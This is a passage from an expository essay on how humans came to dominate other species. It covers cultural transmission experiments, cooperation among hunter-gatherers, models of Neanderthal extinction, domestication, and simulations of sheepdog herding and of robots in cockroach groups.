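François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and came to a different conclusion in 2021. They argued that people improve a device through technical reasoning, the ability to think without words about the physical properties of objects and apply what they learn to new cases. In their experiment, people understood the wheel better after reproducing a predecessor's version. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), people who worked on the wheel without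 help from others also came to understand it better.

Högberg and colleagues then ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again and were unrelated to scores on the test of paired wheels. But the researchers also graded the written theories, which improved over the first four generations, and found that people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. They concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare pictures of wheels when they had practised building them.

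This is a serious objection to the claim that understanding did not improve at all, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. All the Gothenburg chains passed on both theories and wheels, so people who inherited a fast wheel may simply have found it easier to describe one.

The wheel was also easy to improve without understanding it, because it had only four parts to adjust and people could see from their time after each attempt whether they had done better. Someone who prepares manioc gets no such feedback. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied a real technology in 2021, by asking Hadza hunters in Tanzania about the design of their bows. The hunters understood some of the ways a bow's design affects its performance but not others. This fits neither the idea that toolmakers fully understand their tools nor the idea that they copy them without any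 understanding.

Partial understanding of a technique may be enough while conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people need to know why a technique works when they have to change it, for example when the usual material runs out. A bow maker who knows what sinew does in a bow can look for a substitute. Such knowledge would have been especially important for people moving into new territory, where they hunted animals that had never encountered humans.

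### How much cleverer individual humans are

Most of the evidence for the cultural niche compares humans with other humans. Franklin's men and the Netsilik were equally intelligent, as were the first and fifth students in each chain and the Polar Inuit before and after the epidemic. These cases show how much inherited know-how helps people who already have human brains, but they cannot show how much the brains themselves contribute.

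Comparisons between species give some evidence that individual humans are more intelligent than other animals. The children led on three of the four causality tasks. People who knew nothing about stone-knapping worked out how to make sharp flakes on their own, while chimpanzees have to be trained to do it, if they learn at all. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes people with no experience of basket-making who planned and built baskets, and attributes this to their ability to predict what their actions would do. But all these people had grown up surrounded by tools, so their success doesn't measure inborn ability alone. The tests of space and quantities don't support a human advantage, at least at the age of two and a half.

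Boyd and colleagues still argue against giving intelligence the main credit. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are much cleverer than opossums, yet neither chimpanzees nor monkeys have spread across the world as humans have. Intelligence varies gradually among animals, they say, but humans are far better than other animals at learning from others. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a gradual increase in intelligence could have a sudden effect if it took humans past the point where know-how begins to accumulate. Chimpanzees and monkeys may also be a poor example, because they performed so similarly in tests by Schmitt's team.

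### Brains and culture as causes of each other

Many researchers now think that genes and culture shaped each other. Once people have useful things to teach, a child who can learn and remember more has a better chance of surviving, so natural selection favours genes for a larger brain. People with larger brains can learn and invent more, which leaves the next generation with more to learn. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this process may explain the rapid growth of the human brain over the last 500,000 years. Cooking and tools also changed the body, because people who cook and cut up their food can manage with smaller teeth and guts.

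Long human childhoods fit this account. Pinker cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies do not produce as much food as they eat until age 18, and are most productive at 32. Such a long apprenticeship would be a waste if there were little to learn or if hunters usually died young. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further, arguing that advanced human mental abilities are mainly a result of selection for passing on culture efficiently, although researchers usually list these abilities as causes of culture.

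If this is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of human success is due to intelligence and what share to culture. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and their benefits might never have outweighed these drawbacks if people had no know-how to store. But people could not have kept so much know-how without large brains. Genetic evidence will not easily separate the two either. Pinker predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language and social behaviour will show signs of natural selection, but we would expect the same if culture had driven the selection.

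Whether individual reasoning or inherited know-how made the difference depends on the comparison. Know-how explains why the Netsilik ate while Franklin's men starved, and why people today have so much more power over animals than people with the same brains had 45,000 years ago. Both contribute to the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

Hominin brains had roughly doubled in size before stone tools became clearly too complicated for one individual to invent, so cumulative culture may have come too late to explain the early brain growth. Simpler social learning could have started it. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from a Sumatran species, which is sociable in the wild, and a Bornean species, which is more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems, even though both lived in similar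 conditions. We would expect this if selection for learning from others also makes animals better at working things out alone. But two species can differ for many reasons, so one comparison is only suggestive.

Some individual ability probably had to exist before social learning could develop. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* describes a model in which animals that understand too little of their surroundings gain nothing by copying one another, because the others' behaviour is too unreliable a guide, while those that understand a great deal have little need to copy. In this model, social learning takes hold only between these extremes, which would give clever apes living in groups a better starting point than most animals had.

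## Cooperation among humans, and the replacement of the Neanderthals

An expert Netsilik seal hunter could still go hungry if he hunted alone. Each seal uses several breathing holes, and one man can watch only one. The Netsilik spent the winter in large camps so that many hunters could cover many holes at once. The anthropologist Asen Balikci wrote that each hunter also had about a dozen sharing partners, who could each claim a particular part of any seal he caught. With this system, a man who had caught nothing for days could still feed his family.

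### What people gain by cooperating

Some prey is impossible for one person to catch, whatever their equipment. At Lamalera in Indonesia, crews hunt sperm whales from open wooden boats. The harpooner needs rowers to reach the whale and other boats to help kill it and tow it home. Customary rules determine which parts of the whale each person receives.

Sharing also lets people specialise. In the 1980s, Kristen Hawkes and colleagues found that Hadza men who hunted large animals made a kill on only about one day in 30. They could keep hunting because women brought in roots and berries almost every day, and whoever made a kill shared the meat with the camp. An adult chimpanzee finds nearly all its own food, so it could not spend a month on prey that it would probably fail to catch.

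Sharing within a band is little help when the whole band runs out of food. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari protected themselves against this by exchanging gifts, such as beads and arrows, with partners who might live 200 kilometres away. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that when food ran out in one place, people went to stay with their partners in another.

People also cooperate with strangers, partly because others punish those who don't. In 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd described cattle raids by the Turkana, herders in Kenya who had no central government to organise them. The average raiding party had about 300 men, many of whom did not know one another. A man who deserted risked a beating or a fine from his community, even from people who were neither relatives nor friends of the men he had abandoned.

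Chimpanzees do not seem to enforce rules on behalf of others. Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested this in 2012 by letting chimpanzees pull a rope that put food out of a thief's reach. Dominant chimpanzees often pulled the rope when the thief had taken their own food, but the theft of another chimpanzee's food did not make them more likely to pull it.

### Chimpanzees as partners

Chimpanzees understand when they need help. In 2006, Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda. They put food on a board outside the cage and threaded a rope through it, so that a chimpanzee had to pull both ends at once to bring the food closer. Pulling one end alone just drew the rope out. The chimpanzee could unlock a door to let in a partner, and did so more often when the ends were too far apart for it to hold both than when they were close together. When the chimpanzees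 could choose between two partners, they learned to choose the one who was better at the task.

Chimpanzees are less keen than children to cooperate when they don't have to. In a 2011 experiment by Yvonne Rekers and colleagues, three-year-old children preferred to get food by working with a partner even though they could have got the same amount alone, while chimpanzees had no such preference.

Tomasello attributes much of human culture to this difference. In his account, which Ross (2022) summarises in *Comparative Cognitive Science and Convergent Evolution*, a child thinks of a puzzle box as something that "we" are opening, while a chimpanzee thinks of itself as opening the box with another's help. These shared intentions lead people to teach one another and to set rules for the whole group. Chimpanzees may be unable to form such intentions, or they may not care to.

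People also have many more potential partners. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues interviewed Ache hunter-gatherers in Paraguay and Hadza in Tanzania about randomly chosen adults of their own sex from many bands. They asked, for example, whether the two had ever talked, shared meat or hunted together, and whether one had watched the other make a tool. From 1,201 interviews, they estimated how often any two people had such contact and how many partners a person would have in a lifetime.

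An Ache man could expect to watch 302 different men make tools during his life and to hunt with 206. A Hadza man could expect to watch 395 and hunt with 303. A male chimpanzee in a typical community would interact in any way with only about 21 other adult males. Neighbouring chimpanzee groups are usually hostile, and males sometimes kill males from other groups. Chimpanzees also die younger, so two males who reach adulthood together can expect six years in which both are alive, compared with about 27 years for two hunter-gatherers.

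This difference affects which skills a population can keep. By Henrich's formula, keeping a skill with α/β = 5 requires about 83 individuals to learn from. A hunter-gatherer meets far more than that, but a male chimpanzee meets only about a quarter as many.

The estimates are rough. The Ache were recalling life before 1970 about 40 years later, and the calculation assumes the chance of contact is the same every year. The chimpanzee figure also leaves out females, who may carry techniques between groups. But these problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

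Contact between people in different bands was more closely associated with ritual ties than with kinship. One such tie was the lifelong bond between an Ache person and whoever had washed them or cut their umbilical cord at birth. The Ache also held yearly club fights that brought several bands together. Hill and colleagues suggest that these fights are one reason the Ache had more contact per year than the Hadza.

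### Planning and agreeing in words

Language lets people agree on a plan before they need it. The people posted along the lanes at a bison drive had to know where to stand, when to move and what to do if the herd turned. Someone could have shown them some of this on the spot, but it is hard to see how anyone could have arranged it without words days before the herd arrived. People can also use language to make promises, state rules that newcomers can learn, and warn others about cheaters.

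Experiments support the idea that communication helps people take the risk of cooperating. In 2014, Shona Duguid and colleagues gave pairs of four-year-old children and pairs of chimpanzees a choice between a small reward that each could get alone and a larger one that they could get only together. Both species coordinated well when they risked little by waiting for their partner and could see the partner easily. When the researchers made cooperation riskier and the partner harder to see, the children talked more and still coordinated, while the chimpanzees succeeded less often. In a 1995 review, David Sally found that adults also cooperate much more in laboratory games if they can talk first, even when nobody can enforce their agreements.

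Wolves and lions hunt together without language, so not all cooperation requires it. Language matters most when a plan is new or complicated, or involves people who have never worked together. Speech leaves no direct trace, so nobody knows when language began, and archaeologists cannot check whether human power over animals grew soon afterward.

### Bonobos, ants and elephants

Bonobos are evidence that friendly relations between groups are not enough to produce technology. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported in 2023 that bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo groom and share food with members of neighbouring groups. Yet wild bonobos use fewer tools than chimpanzees, and almost none to get food.

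Ants cooperate on a far larger scale. There are roughly 20 quadrillion of them, and a leafcutter colony can have several million workers. Leafcutters grow a fungus on chewed leaves and remove competing moulds, and a young queen carries a piece of the fungus to her new nest. Other ants tend aphids for the sugary liquid the aphids excrete. These ants drive off predators, carry the aphids to fresh plants and sometimes eat surplus aphids. Amazon ants raid the nests of related species and carry off the pupae. The workers that emerge accept the raiders' nest as their own, feed the raiders and rear their young.

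These ants dominate other species in the same sense that humans do, but each kind of ant controls only one or a few species, using behaviour that evolved over millions of years. A leafcutter colony cannot learn to keep aphids by watching a neighbouring colony that does. Humans have domesticated dozens of animals and hundreds of plants in about 11,000 years, far too quickly to have evolved a separate instinct for each.

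The Argentine ant is better evidence that cooperation can bring power by itself. Neighbouring colonies fight one another in its native South America, but in southern Europe, where people introduced it by accident, workers from nests thousands of kilometres apart treat one another as nestmates. The species has displaced many native ants there without any new tool or weapon, apparently because colonies that don't fight one another can support more workers. It also left some of its old competitors and parasites behind, so peace between nests may not be the whole explanation. Displacing other ants is also a much narrower kind of power than humans have.

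Elephants have rich social lives, large brains and long memories. Ross describes herds that follow older females who have made good decisions in the past, share the care of calves, and gather in clans of hundreds that recognise one another. Elephants also seem to call one another by something like names. In several South African reserves, young bulls that had grown up without older males repeatedly killed rhinoceroses. They stopped soon after wardens brought in older bulls. Ross interprets this as elephants enforcing a norm.

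Yet elephants do not control other species. Ross points out that they produce fewer new behaviours than humans do, and they have no technology that improves over generations. They are an imperfect test, though, because a huge plant-eater has little to gain from killing or herding other animals. Elephants show that a close, long-lived society does not necessarily develop power over other species, but such a society might do so if it had more use for that power.

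### The Neanderthals as rivals

The Neanderthals are a harder case, because they had nearly everything that seems to have made humans powerful. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans. They used fire, fixed stone points to spears with birch tar, and hunted large animals in groups. Even so, they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe.

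Longer-range weapons could have given modern humans an advantage. Laure Metz and colleagues argued in 2023 that small stone points from Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in the Rhône valley in France, were arrowheads that modern humans made about 54,000 years ago. No bows survive there, so the argument depends on the size of the points and the damage to their tips.

Even if Metz's team is right that modern humans used bows at the site, they did not stay. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* (Slimak, Vimala and colleagues, 2024) describes their occupation as temporary. Neanderthals lived at the shelter afterwards, and modern humans did not return until about 42,000 years ago. Bows may have eventually helped modern humans, but they did not enable them to replace the Neanderthals quickly.

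Some archaeologists doubt that Neanderthals were inferior to modern humans. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed claims that modern humans had advantages such as better weapons, hunting methods and diets. They compared Neanderthals with modern humans living at the same time, since a comparison with people who lived thousands of years later would be unfair. They found too little difference in the archaeological record to explain the Neanderthals' extinction.

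That is a strong argument against a large gap in ability, but a small advantage could have been decisive even if archaeologists can't detect it. In 1989, Ezra Zubrow calculated that Neanderthals could have died out within about 30 generations if their death rate had been only about 2 per cent higher than that of modern humans.

### Competition and small numbers

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, modelled how a difference in culture could have had this effect. They started from a standard equation for two populations that compete for the same resources:

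dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + bM)/K)

Here N is the number of modern humans, M is the number of Neanderthals, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The modern human population grows at rate r when there is no shortage of resources. K is the number of modern humans the area can support, and b measures how much each Neanderthal reduces the resources available to modern humans. A matching equation describes the Neanderthal population.

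Suppose a valley can feed 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,200 modern humans, and each person uses the same amount of food. When the two populations together reach 1,000, the Neanderthal population stops growing, but the modern human population can still increase. As it does, the total rises above 1,000, and the Neanderthals decline until none are left. This happens even if only 20 modern humans arrive at first.

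In the model, a higher level of culture lets a population support more people, and a larger population can sustain a higher level of culture. The Neanderthals therefore start with an advantage, because they are more numerous. A small group of modern humans can still replace them if its cultural advantage is large enough, and that cultural advantage then grows as the group does.

The model shows that competition could have caused the Neanderthals' extinction, but it represents culture as a single number. Its result is therefore the same whether the valley fed more modern humans because they had better traps or because they shared food more widely. The model also does not explain why Neanderthals did not copy whatever made their rivals more successful.

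Vaesen, who had questioned the link between population size and toolkits, argues that Neanderthals could have died out without being inferior or even competing with anyone. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals for up to 10,000 years, using birth and death rates based on modern hunter-gatherers. They ran each version of the simulation ten times.

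Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. Allee effects, the problems animals have when there are too few of them, were much more serious. People in a sparse population may struggle to find mates, for example. The researchers represented this with the equation:

E = 0.33 × N/(N + A)

E is the share of women who give birth in a given year, N is the population, and A is the strength of the Allee effect. Without an Allee effect, a third of women give birth each year, so the average gap between births is three years. For a population of 1,000, an A of 200 lengthens the gap to about 3.6 years, and at least one of the ten simulated populations died out. An A of 301 lengthens it to about four years, and all ten died out. Gaps among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so extinction would not require an extraordinary change in birth spacing.

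However, the simulated population grows by less than 1 per cent a year even without Allee effects, so a modest fall in births would make it shrink. Hunter-gatherers who survive with four-year gaps between births must have lower death rates or some other advantage. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals either. The model shows that small numbers could have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction, and Vaesen and colleagues present this as a null hypothesis, a simple explanation that more complicated ones have to improve on.

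Neanderthals survived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years, so it is also a surprising coincidence that they vanished when modern humans arrived. Vaesen's team suggests that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman 2017) offers another explanation that doesn't require modern humans to have been superior. In its model, both populations grow and shrink by chance, but modern humans keep arriving from Africa. Modern humans who die out in one area can therefore be replaced by new arrivals, while Neanderthal losses are harder to reverse.

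### Genetic evidence of isolation

Neanderthal groups may have had too little contact with one another to share mates, help or know-how. The best-known evidence comes from Thorin, a male Neanderthal whose remains Slimak's team found at Grotte Mandrin. He lived about 50,000 years ago, but his genome indicates that his lineage had split from that of other late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago. The researchers found no sign of later interbreeding with the other known late European Neanderthals, even though some lived nearby, and concluded that his people had been isolated for some 50,000 years.

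This conclusion depends on when Thorin lived. Geneticists can estimate how long ago a person lived from the number of mutations in their DNA, since an earlier person's lineage had less time to accumulate them. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Thorin's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, and got a date of around 100,000 years ago. If that were right, he would have lived soon after the split and there would be no long isolation to explain. But several dating methods support the later date, and the chemistry of his teeth fits the cold, open landscape of that time. Mutations may have accumulated at an unusual rate in his maternal line.

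Neanderthals at Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia had inherited long, identical stretches of DNA from both parents, and these stretches made up to a third of their genomes. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* takes this as evidence that they belonged to a small community, although women apparently moved between communities.

Newer evidence from northwestern Europe weakens the case that all Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. The best-preserved genome, from Goyet in Belgium, showed no sign of recent mating between close relatives. That individual's population had shared ancestors with Neanderthals in Croatia only about 10,000 years earlier. The researchers concluded that these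 Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in Siberia.

They also found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, which is evidence against a gradual genetic decline. This barely weakens Vaesen's model, because inbreeding was only a minor factor in it. However, *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* attributes unusual features in the bones of one western group to inbreeding, so conditions probably varied from place to place.

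Fotiadou's team found that almost all late European Neanderthals came from a single maternal lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Neanderthals had apparently retreated to southwestern France during a very cold period and then spread out again. Their numbers fell sharply between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago, when modern humans were already in Europe. This timing fits competition with modern humans better than a long, steady decline, although mitochondrial DNA records only part of a population's history.

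### Climate and interbreeding

Neanderthals had survived several ice ages, so cold alone is a weak explanation for their extinction. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations to estimate where Neanderthals and modern humans could live. They found that the two populations used similar habitats, and concluded that competition mattered more than climate. A later simulation led to the same conclusion, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*.

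Climate could still have made Neanderthals more vulnerable by separating their groups. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed the same or grew while their population fell. It suggests that scattered groups may have been unable to move from poorer areas to better ones.

Modern humans also had children with Neanderthals, and most people outside Africa still carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes a model in which the more numerous modern humans gradually absorbed the Neanderthals. Villa and Roebroeks favour a similar explanation.

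The genetic exchange between Neanderthals and modern humans looks one-sided. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with sequenced genomes older than 40,000 years had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations. None of the 16 Neanderthals from roughly the last 10,000 years before their extinction had a recent modern human ancestor. One possible reason is that the children of mixed couples grew up in modern human groups, which would have added to the modern human population rather than the Neanderthal one. But interbreeding cannot explain why modern humans were more numerous in the first place.

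### A technological or a social advantage

The evidence for a decisive advantage in weapons is weak. There is somewhat better evidence that modern humans had more contact between groups. Slimak's team points out that early modern humans in Eurasia also lived in small groups, but moved between them more and showed little inbreeding. A band with ties to other groups could find mates, get help in a bad year and return to an area after its first settlers had died out. However, the Belgian Neanderthals seem to have been fairly well connected and disappeared anyway, which counts against a simple version of this explanation.

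More contact between bands would also have helped modern humans keep and improve their tools. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* discusses a proposal that better-connected populations after the Neanderthals' time lost fewer techniques than the scattered ones before them. If so, a better spear at a modern human site could be both a result of the social advantage and a technological advantage. Archaeologists who find such a spear can seldom tell how many bands its maker could visit.

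A clearer test would be a group of Neanderthals that had the same tools as modern humans and still disappeared. The makers of the Châtelperronian tools and ornaments found in France might be such a group, since these objects resemble those of modern humans in some ways. But archaeologists still disagree about whether Neanderthals made them.

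## How people control domesticated animals through their social behaviour

Domestication, the lasting change of a species through living and breeding under human influence, gives people much closer control over animals than hunting does. A herder has to manage an animal for years, while a hunter needs to influence one for only a few minutes. Some of the herder's control depends on social skill with the animals themselves, because many domestic animals follow leaders, keep together or become attached to whoever raises them. The rest depends on fences, ropes and power over breeding.

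### Why people domesticated some species and not others

Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century travellers reported that hunters' families on several continents kept young bears, wolves, moose and monkeys as pets. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, concluded from such reports in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* that people must have captured every promising species many times over. In the 1865 version, he wrote that a species could be domesticated only if it was hardy, had an inborn liking for people, loved comfort, was useful, bred freely and was easy to tend.

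A Shetland fisherman once raised a seal that liked people very much. When it grew up, it pushed the children about and snapped at strangers, so he dropped it in the sea far from home, but it swam back to his hut. Galton thought the fisherman would have caught and bred more seals if this one had been useful.

Galton used "easy to tend" mainly to mean living in herds. A herdsman who sees one ox in a forest knows that the others are close, and frightened oxen gallop off together. Galton compared animals without this instinct to "a falling necklace of beads whose string is broken".

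The geographer Jared Diamond argues that people cannot domesticate a species if it takes too much food to raise, grows too slowly, won't breed in captivity, is dangerous, panics easily or has an unsuitable social structure. Large carnivores take too much food because raising an animal requires about ten kilograms of food per kilogram of body weight, so a carnivore raised on livestock would require about a hundred kilograms of plants per kilogram. The best social structure, according to Diamond, is a herd with a clear rank order that tolerates other herds nearby.

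Lists of traits that make a species suitable for domestication are easy to draw up in hindsight. In *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?*, Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested four of the proposed traits across 65 hoofed species: body weight, variety of diet, group living and capture myopathy, a severe form of muscle damage that being chased or handled can cause. Only capture myopathy made a significant difference, and species prone to it were less likely to have been domesticated. Zebras are prone to it and horses are not, although their social lives are very similar. Steklis and colleagues suggest that zebras kept the condition because they continued to live among many large predators, where a violent flight response was useful.

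Herd life may still be useful to herders, but it cannot by itself separate farmed species from the rest, because many antelopes live in herds too. The scoring is also debatable. The team counted horses and camels as easier to domesticate than sheep and cattle because people went through fewer stages with them. But people had already kept other livestock for thousands of years when they domesticated horses and camels, so the higher score may reflect the herders' skill more than the animals' nature. All four traits together explained only about a fifth of the variation.

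The archaeologist Melinda Zeder proposed in 2012 that animals came under human control through three pathways. Larson and Fuller (2014), in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication*, used her scheme to sort 32 early domestications.

- On the commensal pathway, wild animals came to human camps and villages for scraps, or for the mice that lived on the scraps. Tamer animals did better because they fled less. Dogs, chickens and guinea pigs came this way.
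- On the prey pathway, hunters who had made game scarce began to manage what was left. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent were killing mainly young males and letting the females breed. This gradually turned into herding sheep, goats and cattle.
- On the directed pathway, people who already had livestock set out to domesticate another species for a particular purpose. They wanted horses, donkeys and camels largely for transport.

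Only the directed pathway began with a plan to domesticate animals. The prey pathway began with armed hunting, since hunters had no reason to manage wild sheep until they had killed too many of them.

### The social habits that herders use

Sheep follow whichever sheep walks off first. *Traveling pulse emerges from coupled intermittent walks* describes small groups of Merinos that grazed until one left, walked after it, and grazed again when one stopped. In *Scalable Rules for Coherent Group Motion in a Gregarious Vertebrate*, researchers in the south of France trained ewes for two weeks to walk to a panel for food, then used one trained ewe at a time to set off movement in untrained flockmates. Shepherds have long led flocks in much the same way, using a tame sheep wearing a bell.

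People can control cattle by taking a high place in the herd's rank order. In the 1970s, Dale Lott and Benjamin Hart described how Fulani herders in Nigeria managed their cattle without fences or horses. When a bull threatened a herdsman, the man shouted and charged at it with a raised stick, much as a higher-ranking bull would have charged. The herders also stroked and scratched the cattle, as cattle lick one another. A man weighs perhaps a tenth as much as a bull, so his rank depends on the bull never fighting him in earnest.

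Newly hatched chicks become attached to a mother almost at once, and in their first hours they will accept nearly any moving object as one, according to Nautilus' *Animals Bow to Their Mechanical Overlords*. A person who is there during those hours can therefore get chicks to follow them without looking or sounding like a hen.

Ducks stay so close together that a herder can treat the flock as one large animal. In the late 1990s, Richard Vaughan and colleagues built a wheeled robot that moved a flock of ducks across an arena to a place the researchers had chosen. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* mentions similar work with sheep and cattle.

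### How a dog moves a flock

Every wary animal has a flight distance, the distance at which it moves away from an approaching person or dog. A handler can make the animal walk away by stepping just inside this distance, and let it stop by stepping back. A cow generally goes forward when someone approaches from behind its shoulder, and backs up or turns when someone approaches from the front. This stops working if the handler or dog gets too close. *Optimal Flow*, a study of sheep in abattoirs, notes that if a dog stands too near, sheep may turn to face it or climb on one another.

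Sheep can be herded because they both flee from an approaching dog and crowd towards the middle of the flock, which puts other sheep between them and the danger. If they only fled, the flock would scatter. Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) showed in *Solving the shepherding problem* that a dog needs only a simple rule to control a flock using these two reactions.

In one simulation of herding, a sheep ignores the dog until it comes within 65 metres. The sheep then chooses a direction by adding up several weighted influences. Avoiding sheep that are too close has a weight of 2. Moving towards the centre of its neighbours has a weight of 1.05, slightly more than moving away from the dog, which has a weight of 1. Each sheep also tends to keep going in the same direction, with some random error.

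The dog moves half as fast again as the sheep and follows this rule at every step:

1. If any sheep is within three times the sheep's normal spacing, stand still, because going closer might split the flock.
2. Otherwise, if any sheep is too far from the centre of the flock, head for a point just behind the farthest one, so that it runs back towards the others.
3. Otherwise, head for a point behind the whole flock, on the far side from the target, and drive it forward.

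"Too far" depends on the size of the flock:

f(N) = r × N^(2/3)

Here N is the number of sheep, r is the distance within which they push one another apart, and f(N) is the farthest a sheep can be from the centre before the dog goes to fetch it. The radius of a perfectly round flock would grow with the square root of N. The exponent of 2/3 allows more room because real flocks are irregular.

With 46 sheep and r set to one metre, the limit is about 12.8 metres from the flock's centre. If the farthest sheep is 15 metres out, the dog goes round behind it. Once every sheep is within the limit, the dog goes behind the flock and drives it. For 92 sheep the limit is about 20.4 metres, so doubling the flock increases the limit by about 59 per cent.

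Real sheepdogs weave from side to side behind a flock, and earlier programmers had written this movement into their simulated dogs. Strömbom's simulated dog weaves without being programmed to, because sheep drift off on one side of the flock and then the other.

The team compared the simulation with three herding runs in South Australia, in which 46 Merino ewes and a Kelpie (an Australian working dog) wore satellite trackers. The handler told the dog to bring the sheep home and gave it little further help. Both the real and the simulated dog were most often about ten metres from the centre of the flock, and they split their time between driving and collecting in similar proportions. But this was one dog and one flock, and the researchers had set some of the simulation's values to imitate them. The match shows that the rule is enough to herd sheep realistically, but not that dogs follow it.

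The rule also depends heavily on how the sheep behave. It always worked when each simulated sheep was drawn towards the centre of a group of neighbours that made up at least 53 per cent of the flock, about 25 sheep in a flock of 46. When sheep responded to far fewer neighbours, the flock broke into groups and the dog usually failed. Strömbom and colleagues then had the dog bring in one group at a time. With 201 sheep, it succeeded in 56 of 100 runs, and in the others it typically got stuck between two groups.

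Later researchers found several things the model leaves out. *Path Planning for Shepherding a Swarm in a Cluttered Environment* (2020) objects that the model's dog and sheep move at fixed speeds, although a real dog can put more pressure on sheep by closing in quickly. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (2019) points out that the simulated dog does little to avoid disturbing the flock as it moves to a new position, which probably makes both dog and sheep run more than necessary. *Drone approach parameters leading to lower stress sheep flocking and movement* adds that such models ignore barking and other noise.

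The model may also give the dog too much information, since the dog always knows where the centre of the flock is. *Swarm shepherding using bearing-only measurements* presents a method for a shepherd that knows the direction of each sheep but not its distance. According to *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* (2025), other researchers have designed dogs that notice only nearby sheep and can herd sheep that have no tendency to flock.

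Observations of real animals support parts of the model and correct others. *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions* reports that in farm yards single sheep broke away more than three times a minute, far more often than groups did, so fetching strays is much of a dog's work. The dogs mostly stalked and moved around the sheep, and the researchers never saw one bite. In 2024, Vivek Jadhav and colleagues tracked a dog with flocks of 14 sheep and found that the sheep also matched their direction to one another's, with those in front influencing those behind. The sheep in Strömbom's model don't follow this rule. It leaves the dog even less to do, because turning the front of the flock turns the rest.

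### Robots that cockroaches accept

A herding dog controls sheep from outside the flock, by threatening them. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, tried to influence animals from inside the group. Cockroaches are not domestic animals, but their social behaviour is simple enough for the researchers to describe with equations.

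They put 16 cockroaches in an arena one metre across with two small shelters, each big enough for all of them. The insects wander about at random, stay longer in darker places and stay longer where others are resting. This is enough for the group to settle under one shelter without a leader, and without any insect having compared the two. An insect's chance of leaving a shelter in a given moment is:

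Q = θ / (1 + ρ((x + βr)/S)^n)

Here θ is the rate at which a cockroach would leave an empty shelter, which is higher for brighter shelters. The shelter has room for S cockroaches and contains x cockroaches and r robots, and β measures how much a robot counts compared with a cockroach. The values of ρ and n set how strongly company reduces the leaving rate. Suppose S is 40, ρ is 100, n is 2 and a robot counts as much as a cockroach. Each cockroach then leaves at half the rate θ when there are four occupants, and at a fifth of θ when there are eight. Small early differences between the shelters therefore grow, and a few extra occupants at the right moment can decide the outcome.

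The small robots were wrapped in paper that carried the cockroaches' scent at the same strength as on a live insect. They followed the same rules as the cockroaches, except that in the main experiment they preferred the lighter shelter. When cockroaches without robots settled on one shelter, they chose the lighter one in 27 per cent of cases. With four robots and 12 cockroaches, the group chose it in 61 per cent of trials. In the other 39 per cent, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter.

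Four robots could therefore make an outcome more likely but could not guarantee it. They simply followed rules based on what their designers knew about cockroaches. The designers needed to know much more than the rules contained, and their work included a chemical analysis of the scent, a mathematical model of the insects' behaviour and about 600 three-hour trials.

### Attachment between dogs and people

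Dogs work for people partly because they want human company. This attachment has to begin early. In a 1961 experiment by Daniel Freedman and colleagues, puppies that had no contact with people until they were 14 weeks old remained fearful of them.

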